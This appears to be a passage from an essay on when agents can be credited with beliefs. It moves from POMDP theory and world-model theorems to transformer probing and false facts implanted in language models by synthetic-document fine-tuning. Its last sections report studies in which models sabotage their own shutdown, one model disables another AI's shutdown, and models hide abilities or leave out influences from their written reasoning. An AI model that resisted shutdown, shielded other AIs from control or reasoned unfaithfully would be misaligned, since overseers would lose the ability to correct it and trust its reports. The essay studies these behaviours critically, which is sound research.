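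This is an instance of a standard result, which *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits to Åström in 1965. If reward depends only on the present state and action, and the agent knows T and O, then the best action depends on the agent's history only through its belief state. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. The future depends on the past only by way of the present state, so two histories that lead to the same belief state also lead to the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. Any plan therefore has the same expected reward after either history. The value of a belief state is

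V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The history doesn't appear anywhere in this equation.

### What the result implies about the past

A belief state about the locker is about the present, and each update replaces the one before. Hoerl and McCormack call this temporal updating. Smith had to construct an undercutting explanation for each new piece of behaviour, but in tasks that meet the conditions of the result, such an explanation always exists. Nothing an agent does to earn reward in these tasks could therefore force an observer to attribute a past-directed belief to it.

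The result doesn't show that the agent has no such belief. An agent that kept a complete record of its observations could make the same choices. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the full history meets the paper's condition for an adequate summary, just as a belief state does, so optimal behaviour doesn't reveal which of them the agent keeps.

What the designer counts as the present state also matters. If the parcels contain food that spoils after four hours, the state has to include each parcel's age, because location alone doesn't predict what the robot will find. *ChronosPerseus* (2022) describes a belief update that takes elapsed time as an input, a formal counterpart of an interval timer. A designer could go further and put the whole history into the "present" state. The result would still hold, but we could no longer use it to judge whether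 the agent needs to represent the past.

Real agents also have to approximate, because maintaining an exact belief state is computationally intractable in all but the simplest problems, according to *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). One approximation in *To Distill or Decide?* starts from a fixed guess and uses only a window of recent observations and actions. An agent whose belief state summarizes the past poorly may do better if it also keeps some of the original observations, even in a task where an ideal agent wouldn't need them.

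### Unknown rules and rewards for past events

An agent can use Bayes' rule in this way only if it knows the transition and observation probabilities, a condition that *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) states. A robot that doesn't know how fast parcels disappear is like the dog that learned a new rate of loss after burying its bones. To make the best choice, the robot may need more than an estimate of where each parcel is now.

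The result holds again if the robot uses a larger present-tensed state. It can treat the unknown rate as part of the hidden state and keep a probability for each combination of rate and location. Suppose it left a parcel two hours ago and thinks the corridor is equally likely to be quiet, with 10% of parcels disappearing each hour, or busy, with 50% disappearing.

| | Parcel still there | Parcel gone |
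|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 | 0.095 |
| Busy corridor | 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 | 0.375 |

The overall probability that the parcel is there is 0.53. If the robot learns that the corridor is busy, it can discard the top row, which leaves 0.125 out of 0.5, or 25%. If it learns that the corridor is quiet, the probability is 81%. Both answers are right, and the robot didn't have to look up the time it left the parcel.

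We don't have to attribute a belief about the past to an ideal agent just because it learns a rule afterwards, since it may have prepared a separate answer for each rule it might learn. Such an agent wouldn't have separate states for the parcel and the rate, because the four probabilities don't split into two independent parts. An agent that stored the time of delivery and its estimate of the rate in two separate states would give the same answers. We can't tell these agents apart from behaviour alone if they had already considered every rule they might learn.

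Reward can also depend on history. Suppose the robot earns a reward for visiting the locker and then the charging station. When it reaches the station, a map of the building as it is now doesn't show whether the robot has already been to the locker. A designer can add a flag to the state that changes after the locker visit. Reward then depends only on the enlarged state, and the belief state is again sufficient.

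The flag might represent that the robot has visited the locker, or it might mean only "charging station next". If the robot uses the flag only to select its next destination, the second reading is enough. But the robot might also use the flag to work out whether the parcel was there at the time, or who could have seen it at the locker. The second reading would then need a separate instruction for each use, and Bennett's unification rule would begin to favour attributing a belief about the past.

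### A theorem about general agents

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent doesn't need to represent the world, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have a world model if it succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks. Their term "world model" means an approximation of the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that a given action will turn one state into another. Each probability is general in content, since it concerns every occasion on which the agent performs that action in that state.

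The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't choose at random. It receives goals, which can be sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or alternatives, of which it needs to achieve only one. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

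For any such agent with n above 1, an observer who knows only how it responds to goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.03 for depth 501. For rare events, the error can be large compared with P, so a competent agent may know very little about them.

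Richens and colleagues recover the model by giving the agent goals that work like bets. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door ten times, where each push has a 70% chance of opening it. The robot first turns left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. When k is 6, an ideal robot turns right, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, it turns left, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. An observer who sees the robot switch at k = 7 estimates the probability that a push opens the door as 7/10, or 0.7. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less accurate.

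They tried a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model, even if it is optimal, and that an observer can't recover anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that don't see the whole state.

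### Whether the model is a general belief

Richens and colleagues prove that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, the pattern of its responses to goals and circumstances. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense.

A gigantic lookup table shows why it is right to be careful about inferring beliefs from behavior. Someone could calculate the best response to every goal in every situation and store the answers in the table without storing any transition probabilities. An observer could still recover the probabilities from the table's responses. But if beliefs are inner states, the table may not contain a general belief about those probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that people can view even a policy for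 choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, the recovered model is a much better candidate for a belief. The figure of 0.7 unites the robot's choices across many bets, as the unification rule requires. The philosopher David Armstrong counts a disposition to move from "I am pushing this door" to "it will probably open" as a general belief, but only if the agent has those two particular beliefs for the disposition to connect. The bets show only a disposition to turn left or right. The case for a belief would be more convincing if the same figure also explained when the robot took another route, how long it waited before giving up, and which tools it carried.

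The theorem is less helpful with false beliefs, because the model it guarantees is approximately correct. Suppose an engineer replaces the door with one that opens on 20% of pushes, and the robot keeps betting as though the figure were 70%. That would be better evidence of a belief than its earlier success, because the robot's choices would reflect its training rather than how the new door behaves. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's own model, right or wrong, if we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to find out.

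What the agent believes can also remain unsettled. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two worlds with different hidden workings that produce the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does. An agent would make the same predictions whichever world's workings it had learned, so behaviour based on those predictions couldn't show which generalization it believed.

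The theorem is therefore strong evidence that capable agents behave in line with accurate generalizations about their environment, but only weak evidence that they have a separate state for each one.

### Comparing agents with devices

Before asking which beliefs a system has, an observer may want to know whether to attribute beliefs and goals to it at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate this. It defines a device as a system that an observer describes by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent as one that the observer describes by what it is trying to achieve. The method gives the two kinds of description equal prior probability, works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and applies Bayes' rule.

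Their system is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of fixed reactions. In the agent descriptions, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of the device description is an average over all the sets of reactions, and that of the agent description is an average over all the goals and error rates, so neither is judged only by its best version. This penalises flexible descriptions, much as BIC does.

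The scores in the table are the natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
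| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, a difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon also counts as an agent, because a set of simple reactions would rarely have reached a balloon that was so hard to get to. The agent that changed its mind scores 30.30 if the calculation allows occasional changes of goal. If it doesn't, the score is 92.14 and the device is the better explanation.

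The method depends heavily on which descriptions the observer includes. It gives random movement a 92% probability of coming from a device, but only because the calculation allows just two options, agent or device, and the agent description is slightly worse. The triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid them, but nobody had listed that goal. Orseau and colleagues present the result as a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

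An observer could use the same calculation to compare an agent that keeps a belief state about the present with one that keeps a record of the past. The framework allows this because it covers rewards that depend on history and agents that are still learning about their environment. But in a task where the belief state is sufficient, both agents can have the same probability of making each choice. The evidence then multiplies the observer's odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

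### Why simplicity can't separate wants from planning

The starting odds might come from simplicity. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a description more prior weight the shorter it is as a computer program. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work when the observer has to infer what someone wants and how well they plan at the same time. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the philosopher of belief.)

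"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and mistakes. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation and has to find a pair (p, R) that produces this behaviour. Any reward function will do, because some planner will always turn it into that behaviour. This is a formal version of the libertine procedure that Bennett rejected.

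Three absurd pairs of planner and reward fit every pattern of behaviour. In the first, the person wants nothing, and the planner just produces whatever they do. In the second, the person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and plans perfectly. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always chooses the worst option.

These absurd pairs can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. A program that contains any pair that fits can work out the behaviour from it, and needs only a few more instructions to turn that behaviour into an absurd pair. By the same reasoning, describing a dog as wanting to avoid bones and always planning in exactly the wrong way is about as simple as describing it as wanting bones and planning sensibly.

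The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a lot of information about human biases. Even without this conjecture, simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

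Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only agents that mostly plan well and want one of four balloons. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that can't be inferred from observations. Bennett's restrictions on beliefs and desires serve a similar purpose. The two explanations of the dog's digging already share a desire, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out comparing them, but it does count against choosing between them by which makes the shorter program.

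### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can examine an artificial network's internal activity far more completely than an animal's. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each learned to predict the next symbol in a sequence produced by a process with hidden states. One process had three hidden states and produced the symbols A, B and C.

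An ideal predictor would keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers at the end of the network after each sequence. They then fitted a linear map, a fixed weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the correct points in the triangle. The map reproduced the fractal, including for sequences they hadn't used to fit it. When they randomly reassigned belief states to sequences, the pattern disappeared.

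Another process had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that mattered only for later symbols. If it had kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol, it would have merged the belief states that gave the same prediction.

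These networks predicted symbols but didn't act, and the states that Shai and colleagues found were about the present. A transformer can also access the earlier symbols at every step, so it has a record of the past as well as a summary of the present. But a record of the past, such as footprints in snow, needn't be a belief about the past.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) studied networks that learned the value of actions. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, and it has access to earlier observations only through those numbers. As the networks learned, their numbers carried more information about the belief state for things that mattered to the task, and less about things that didn't. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig,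 Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) used a recurrent network to study how animals predict reward. Neither group built a belief state into the network.

Follow-ups to the 2024 work on transformers bear more directly on whether an agent has one state or two. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how a transformer can perform a form of belief updating when it combines information from earlier symbols. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes combined into a single stream of symbols. One combined belief state would need 242 dimensions, while five separate states need only ten in total. The networks used about ten and kept the processes in separate parts of their activity. When the processes weren't independent, the networks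 still began with separate states and combined them only later in training, although this made their early predictions worse.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, came closest to applying Evans's test for separate states. They trained a transformer on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and found that the transformer's estimates of the two agents occupied separate regions of its activity. They then replaced its estimate of one agent with one from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with that mixture of estimates would predict. This is strong evidence of two states, because the other estimate contributed as before when they changed one. But they report that they couldn't steer every process effectively this way.

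Evidence from an agent's internal states shows how many states it has more reliably than what those states represent. A researcher might interpret a value in a robot's memory as a belief about delivery time when it is only a timer reading. A researcher who trains a decoder to map network activity to beliefs also has to check that the information came from the network and not from the decoder. Replacing a state and watching whether the agent's choices change is a better check than reading the state, because a change shows that the agent uses it.

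### A proposed test

The design below is a proposal, which adapts the test with a rule learned afterwards to a recurrent agent.

1. Build a simulated building in which a robot leaves parcels in closed lockers at different times, and parcels disappear at a rate that varies from one episode to the next. The experimenter sets the probabilities, so they can calculate the correct belief state at every moment.
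2. Train some agents only on episodes in which they find out the rate before they leave any parcels, and others on episodes in which they sometimes find out afterwards. Keep at least one rate out of the training, and stop all further learning before the test.
3. Choose two lockers that are equally likely to be full at the rate the agent has seen, although one parcel is much older. Copy the agent. Show one copy that parcels elsewhere have been disappearing much faster since before the deliveries, and show the other copy nothing new. Let each choose one locker.
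4. Find the parts of the agent's memory that carry the rate and the age of each parcel. Replace the rate in one copy with the rate from the other, and then replace a single age.

If the agent has one state for the rate and a separate state for each parcel, learning a new rate should change its expectations about both lockers, with a larger change for the older parcel's locker. Learning a new age for one parcel should change its expectations about only that parcel's locker. The two copies of the agent have identical histories up to the lesson, so a consistent difference between their choices must come from the lesson. The experimenter should repeat the test with many separately trained agents, because copies of one network count as only one subject.

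Agents that have practised with late lessons will probably pass, but their training will have rewarded them for keeping the ages or preparing an answer for each rate. The same fault weakens many of the animal experiments. Agents without that practice may well fail, since Lambrechts and Bolland's networks lost information that made no difference to their task. Failure would show only that training gave the agents no reason to remember. If agents passed at a rate they had never encountered, without practice at late lessons, that would be much better evidence that they keep ages and rates separately.

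The experimenter can increase the memory needed for prepared answers by increasing the number of rules the agent might learn. With six parcels and 20 possible rules, an agent would need 120 prepared estimates, but it could work them all out from 12 numbers if the time and colour of each delivery were enough to apply every rule. An agent with a small memory would then have to keep something much more like a record of the deliveries. As a baseline, the experimenter could include an agent that can't pass because it keeps only one current estimate for each locker. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a network that chooses its actions from an explicit estimate and a measure of uncertainty, although the experimenter would have to check what the network had learned to encode in those numbers.

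To test for a belief about the past, the experimenter could adapt the test with the gardener and the four flower beds. The robot would see a cleaner pass each locker before or after a delivery there, and learn only later that cleaners empty every locker they pass. If the robot chooses correctly by using the order of these events, editing its memory so that the cleaner passed one locker before the delivery instead of after should make it go back to that locker without changing its other choices.

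## Applying the test to language-model agents

A language-model agent can write "I deleted the file", which neither the dog nor the robot could do. The agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, another program carries it out and adds the result to the text so far, and the model reads the updated text before writing its next command. The model's context window is the text it can process at once.

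Bennett set speech aside partly because an observer has to know something about what a speaker thinks before treating its noises as language. This reason is even stronger for language models. If a dog said "I buried a bone here", we would struggle to explain it without attributing a belief about a burial. But a language model has learned from a large amount of human writing, including many messages admitting to deleting a file, so it might write "I deleted the file" only because those words usually come next in similar text.

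### Reading about the past

The agent's earlier actions are usually recorded in its context window or in a memory file it can open. When it writes "I deleted the file", it may therefore be reporting text it is reading now. This undercutting explanation applies to anything the agent says about its own session, because it requires only a state about the present, such as one with the content "this text contains a command that deletes the file", and no belief about the past.

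However, people can acquire beliefs about the past by reading. A woman who has forgotten where she put her spare key may read in her diary that she buried it under the hedge on Monday. She now believes that she buried it on Monday, although she still can't remember doing it. So the agent may have a past-directed belief even though the record is in its context window. The sentence is still poor evidence of one, because the agent could produce it by copying the record. The observer has to find out whether the agent can do anything with the information besides repeat it.

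Experimenters can erase what a language model retains from a session, an advantage they don't have when testing a dog. Running a model doesn't normally change its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so whatever it retains is either in the text or in internal activity computed from the text. If the experimenter edits the text and makes the model process it again from the beginning, no trace of the original remains.

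### A coding agent and a missing file

The following design is a proposal. A user asks a coding agent to tidy a software project, and the agent deletes a file called rates.csv, which seems unused. Much later, a program fails because it can't find the file, and the agent writes, "I deleted rates.csv earlier, so I'll restore it." The experimenter copies the session from just before this message, changes one thing in the copy, and lets the agent continue. Each version needs many runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

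The simplest change is to remove the record of the deletion, including the command, its result and every later mention of either. If the agent no longer says that it deleted the file, its statement depended on the record, as both explanations predict. If it still says so, it may have inferred this from other traces, such as a version history that lists the agent's changes, or it may be writing the apology that usually follows a missing file.

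To test for a habit of apologising, the experimenter can alter the record to show that a colleague deleted the file. In a hypothetical result, the agent claims responsibility in 95 of 100 runs with the true record and in 30 of 100 with the altered one. The record clearly affects the agent's answer, but the agent also tends to take the blame. A single "I deleted it" would then raise the odds that the agent deleted the file by a factor of only about three.

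Another alteration is to restore the file but leave the record unchanged. "I deleted rates.csv" is still true, but "rates.csv is missing" is now false, as with the bone that the neighbour dug up. An agent that represents only the present state of the project should use the file. An agent that also believes it deleted the file might try to find out who restored it or check whether the restored version is out of date. Doing so would support a past-directed belief, because the folder's current state no longer reflects the deletion. Using the file without investigating would be weaker evidence against such a belief, since the agent may have noticed the oddity and ignored it.

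Finally, the experimenter can withhold a general rule until after the events it applies to. For example, an agent deletes two files from different folders, and a backup program runs once in each folder. The agent then learns that the program copies whatever is in a folder when it runs. One backup ran before the deletion in its folder, so a copy of that file exists. The other ran after, so the agent will have to ask the user for that file. If the experimenter swaps the times of the two backups, the agent should swap its answers about which file has a copy.

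Two details could spoil this version of the test. First, events usually appear in a transcript in the order they happened, so the agent could answer from their position in the text. The experimenter can prevent this by putting the backup times in a log that the agent opens only at the end, much as Povinelli's team showed some children the second videotape first. Second, the model's training data probably includes thousands of discussions of backups, so it may have a learned routine for this question. An invented rule would be better, such as a program that copies only files deleted in the hour before it ran.

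An agent that passes this test is using the order of past events to work out how things are now, which Hoerl and McCormack would call temporal reasoning. But passing wouldn't show that the agent had kept the order in mind. A rule introduced after the events is hard for a dog because the dog must already have stored what the rule applies to, whereas a coding agent can look back at the record of them.

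To test what the agent keeps, the experimenter could ask it for a summary of the session before it learns the rule, and then delete everything but the summary. If the summary gives only the present state of each folder, the agent cannot apply the rule. If it gives the order of the backups and deletions, the agent has kept information about the past before knowing what it would be asked. This is close to the unexpected question that Zentall wants to ask animals, although an agent whose training rewarded detailed summaries may write down everything.

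### Facts implanted by training

An agent that applies the backup rule may believe it, or may only be complying with a message. The same doubt arises about any generalization that an experimenter supplies in the context window. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead puts a claim into the model's weights. Researchers generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if a false claim were true, and train the model on them. The claim then doesn't have to appear in the text the model is reading.

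Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing, using 24 false claims and mostly Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they generated 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of a claim, and used the most effective set. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject with some fact about it. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

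They then measured how deeply the model believed each claim in three ways.

Generality is whether the model uses the claim without being asked about it. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. Prompting and SDF both did well on such tasks, but neither worked reliably on practical tasks when the claim was blatantly false. Mechanistic editing mostly failed.

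Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test with a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

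For the internal measure, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. A standard probe, trained on ordinary facts, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. A stricter version trained the probe on examples of implanted claims too. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 topics with no implanted claims, trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested whether it could tell true from false on the remaining one.

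| Kind of claim | Example | Could the stricter probe detect SDF claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Two out of five |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

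The claims that passed the strictest test are about particular events, while general claims, such as those about gravity and concrete, are in the groups that failed. The experiment's internal evidence is therefore strongest for beliefs about the past, though not the model's own past, and weaker for general beliefs. The likely reason is plausibility, since a model has little or no information that contradicts a claim about a recent event, but an inverse cube law for gravity conflicts with most of the physics it has learned.

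### Belief or a way of talking

The three measures would be of little use if a model could pass them by learning to talk as though the claim were true. Generality alone doesn't rule this out, because prompted models also used the claims in other tasks but dropped them when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues tested pretence directly by telling a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model kept up the pretence well on open and multiple-choice questions, but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations in which the instructions said the claim was false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed those instructions, the model stopped going along with the claim. Models trained with ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF) behaved quite differently from models that were pretending.

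There is also good evidence that a model can learn to state a claim without learning to apply it well. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. The paraphrases seem to have taught it mainly what to say about cakes, while the varied documents taught it something it could use in a bakery's budget. Bennett's unification rule favours attributing the belief to the model trained on varied documents, because nothing simpler than "cakes bake at 450°F" unites its oven code, safety procedures and budget.

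The result for gravity is less clear. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Someone who regards beliefs as patterns in behaviour can say that the model half-believes the law, while someone who regards them as inner states has to decide which response reflects the model's belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that language models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that we can easily check, and calls the measures of belief the core problem in this kind of work.

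The internal measures don't settle whether a model believes the claims. Standard probes also classified the claims as true in prompted models, which gave them up under pressure, so passing a standard probe doesn't establish a stable belief. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the stricter probe may have detected that difference rather than disbelief, so a model that fails it may still believe the claims.

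For plausible claims, the combined evidence rules out mere parroting but not a very thorough habit of judging and acting as though the claim were true. On Ramsey's and Armstrong's accounts, such a habit is a general belief.

### The warning from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that differ from those humans intend. Saying that an agent schemes attributes a lot to it, including beliefs about what people want and what they will notice.

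The ape studies began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Herb Terrace, a psychologist who hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest utterance, of 16 signs, had no grammatical structure and was a repetitive demand for an orange. Nim may have learned only that signing a lot brought food sooner.

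Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language about beliefs and desires that the results don't justify. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but we would also expect it from models that follow instructions. In another study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers said this showed that models know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

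They also suggest a useful control. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, in a sinister story. An experimenter could set up the same conflict in a harmless story, where the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the conflict explains the wavering without attributing a desire to survive to the model.

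Summerfield and colleagues argue less convincingly that because a model can play many roles, like an actor, its behavior in one scenario tells us little about what the model itself believes or wants. People mostly deal with one role, the helpful assistant, and the agent that deletes files is the model in that role. If attributing beliefs to the assistant lets us predict what it will do in many different situations, Bennett's rule allows the attribution, whatever is true of the model underneath. Saying that an agent deceived someone also requires mental terms, since, as Summerfield and colleagues themselves say, a deceiver must keep an accurate representation of the truth.

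Their demand for controls also applies more to some claims than to others. A claim about how often agents scheme needs a comparison group. But if a developer says its agent never disables a safety check, one well-documented case refutes that claim, whatever the agent believed at the time.

Terrace could explain the chimpanzee Nim's signing as nearly random repetition, but that isn't a serious explanation of a coding agent's work. Even the more parsimonious explanations of what a language model does, such as following instructions or playing a role, attribute quite a lot to it.

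### A simpler explanation of shutdown resistance

An experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, led to a good test of such an explanation. Models working through a series of maths problems received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down, and some of them sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. The richer explanation is that they wanted to survive.

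Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined this in 2025 with a similar environment. When Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths task or save its progress. The researchers suspected that the model didn't know which instruction took priority, so they changed the instructions to test this.

| Version, with 1,000 runs of each | Complied immediately |
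|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% should be interpreted with care because the researchers counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, so a model that tried to hand in its answers early counted the same as one that tampered with the shutdown script. Finding no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

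This is strong evidence against a powerful desire to survive, since the threat of replacement should have triggered it. It is weaker evidence against a mild desire, which a clear instruction might outweigh, and Google DeepMind accepts this. A commenter on the post preferred the explanation that the models recognise that a shutdown would stop them from achieving their goals, but care more about explicit instructions. One of the post's authors replied that this explanation only requires a model to think that being shut down now would prevent it from completing the current task, so there is no need to add a general drive for self-preservation.

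The reader and the author both attribute the same belief about means and ends to the model, and they disagree mainly about how far that belief extends. The experiment resembles outcome devaluation in rats. The models stopped protecting the task once finishing it no longer mattered, so their resistance to shutdown probably depended on a representation of what the shutdown would prevent. The explanation that did well here was simpler in the desires it attributed to the models, but not in the beliefs.

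Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish a task. The wording of the instruction to allow shutdown made a large difference, which fits the simpler explanation that the models were only trying to work out which instruction had priority. But models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put the most important rules. If the simpler explanation were right, we would expect the opposite.

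Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts didn't stress completing a goal, so pressure to finish a task is a less likely explanation. But the model may have been acting out a story about loyalty that the friendly history suggested. A control like the two desserts would replace the other model with something that can't be a friend, such as a database the agent had found useful. If the agent protected the database just as often, it would be hard to attribute the result to concern for another AI.

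### What written reasoning can add

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not be an accurate list of the agent's beliefs. If it were, most of the test would be unnecessary.

Google DeepMind used the written reasoning more carefully, as a source of a possible explanation that the researchers then tested by changing the instructions. The reasoning also revealed a complication that could not be seen from the actions alone. Without an advance warning, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. With the warning, there were fewer failures, but the reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. A model that suspects this may not believe that anyone is going to shut it down.

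Written reasoning can also omit information that affects what a model does. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models mentioned relying on it only 20–30% of the time. So the deletion of rates.csv may affect what the coding agent does even if the agent never writes about it. If the agent does write that it deleted the file, the experimenter still has to change the record and see whether the agent's actions change.

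Training can make the reasoning even less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt, and tested it on new claims. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on the claim without mentioning, even in its written reasoning, that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

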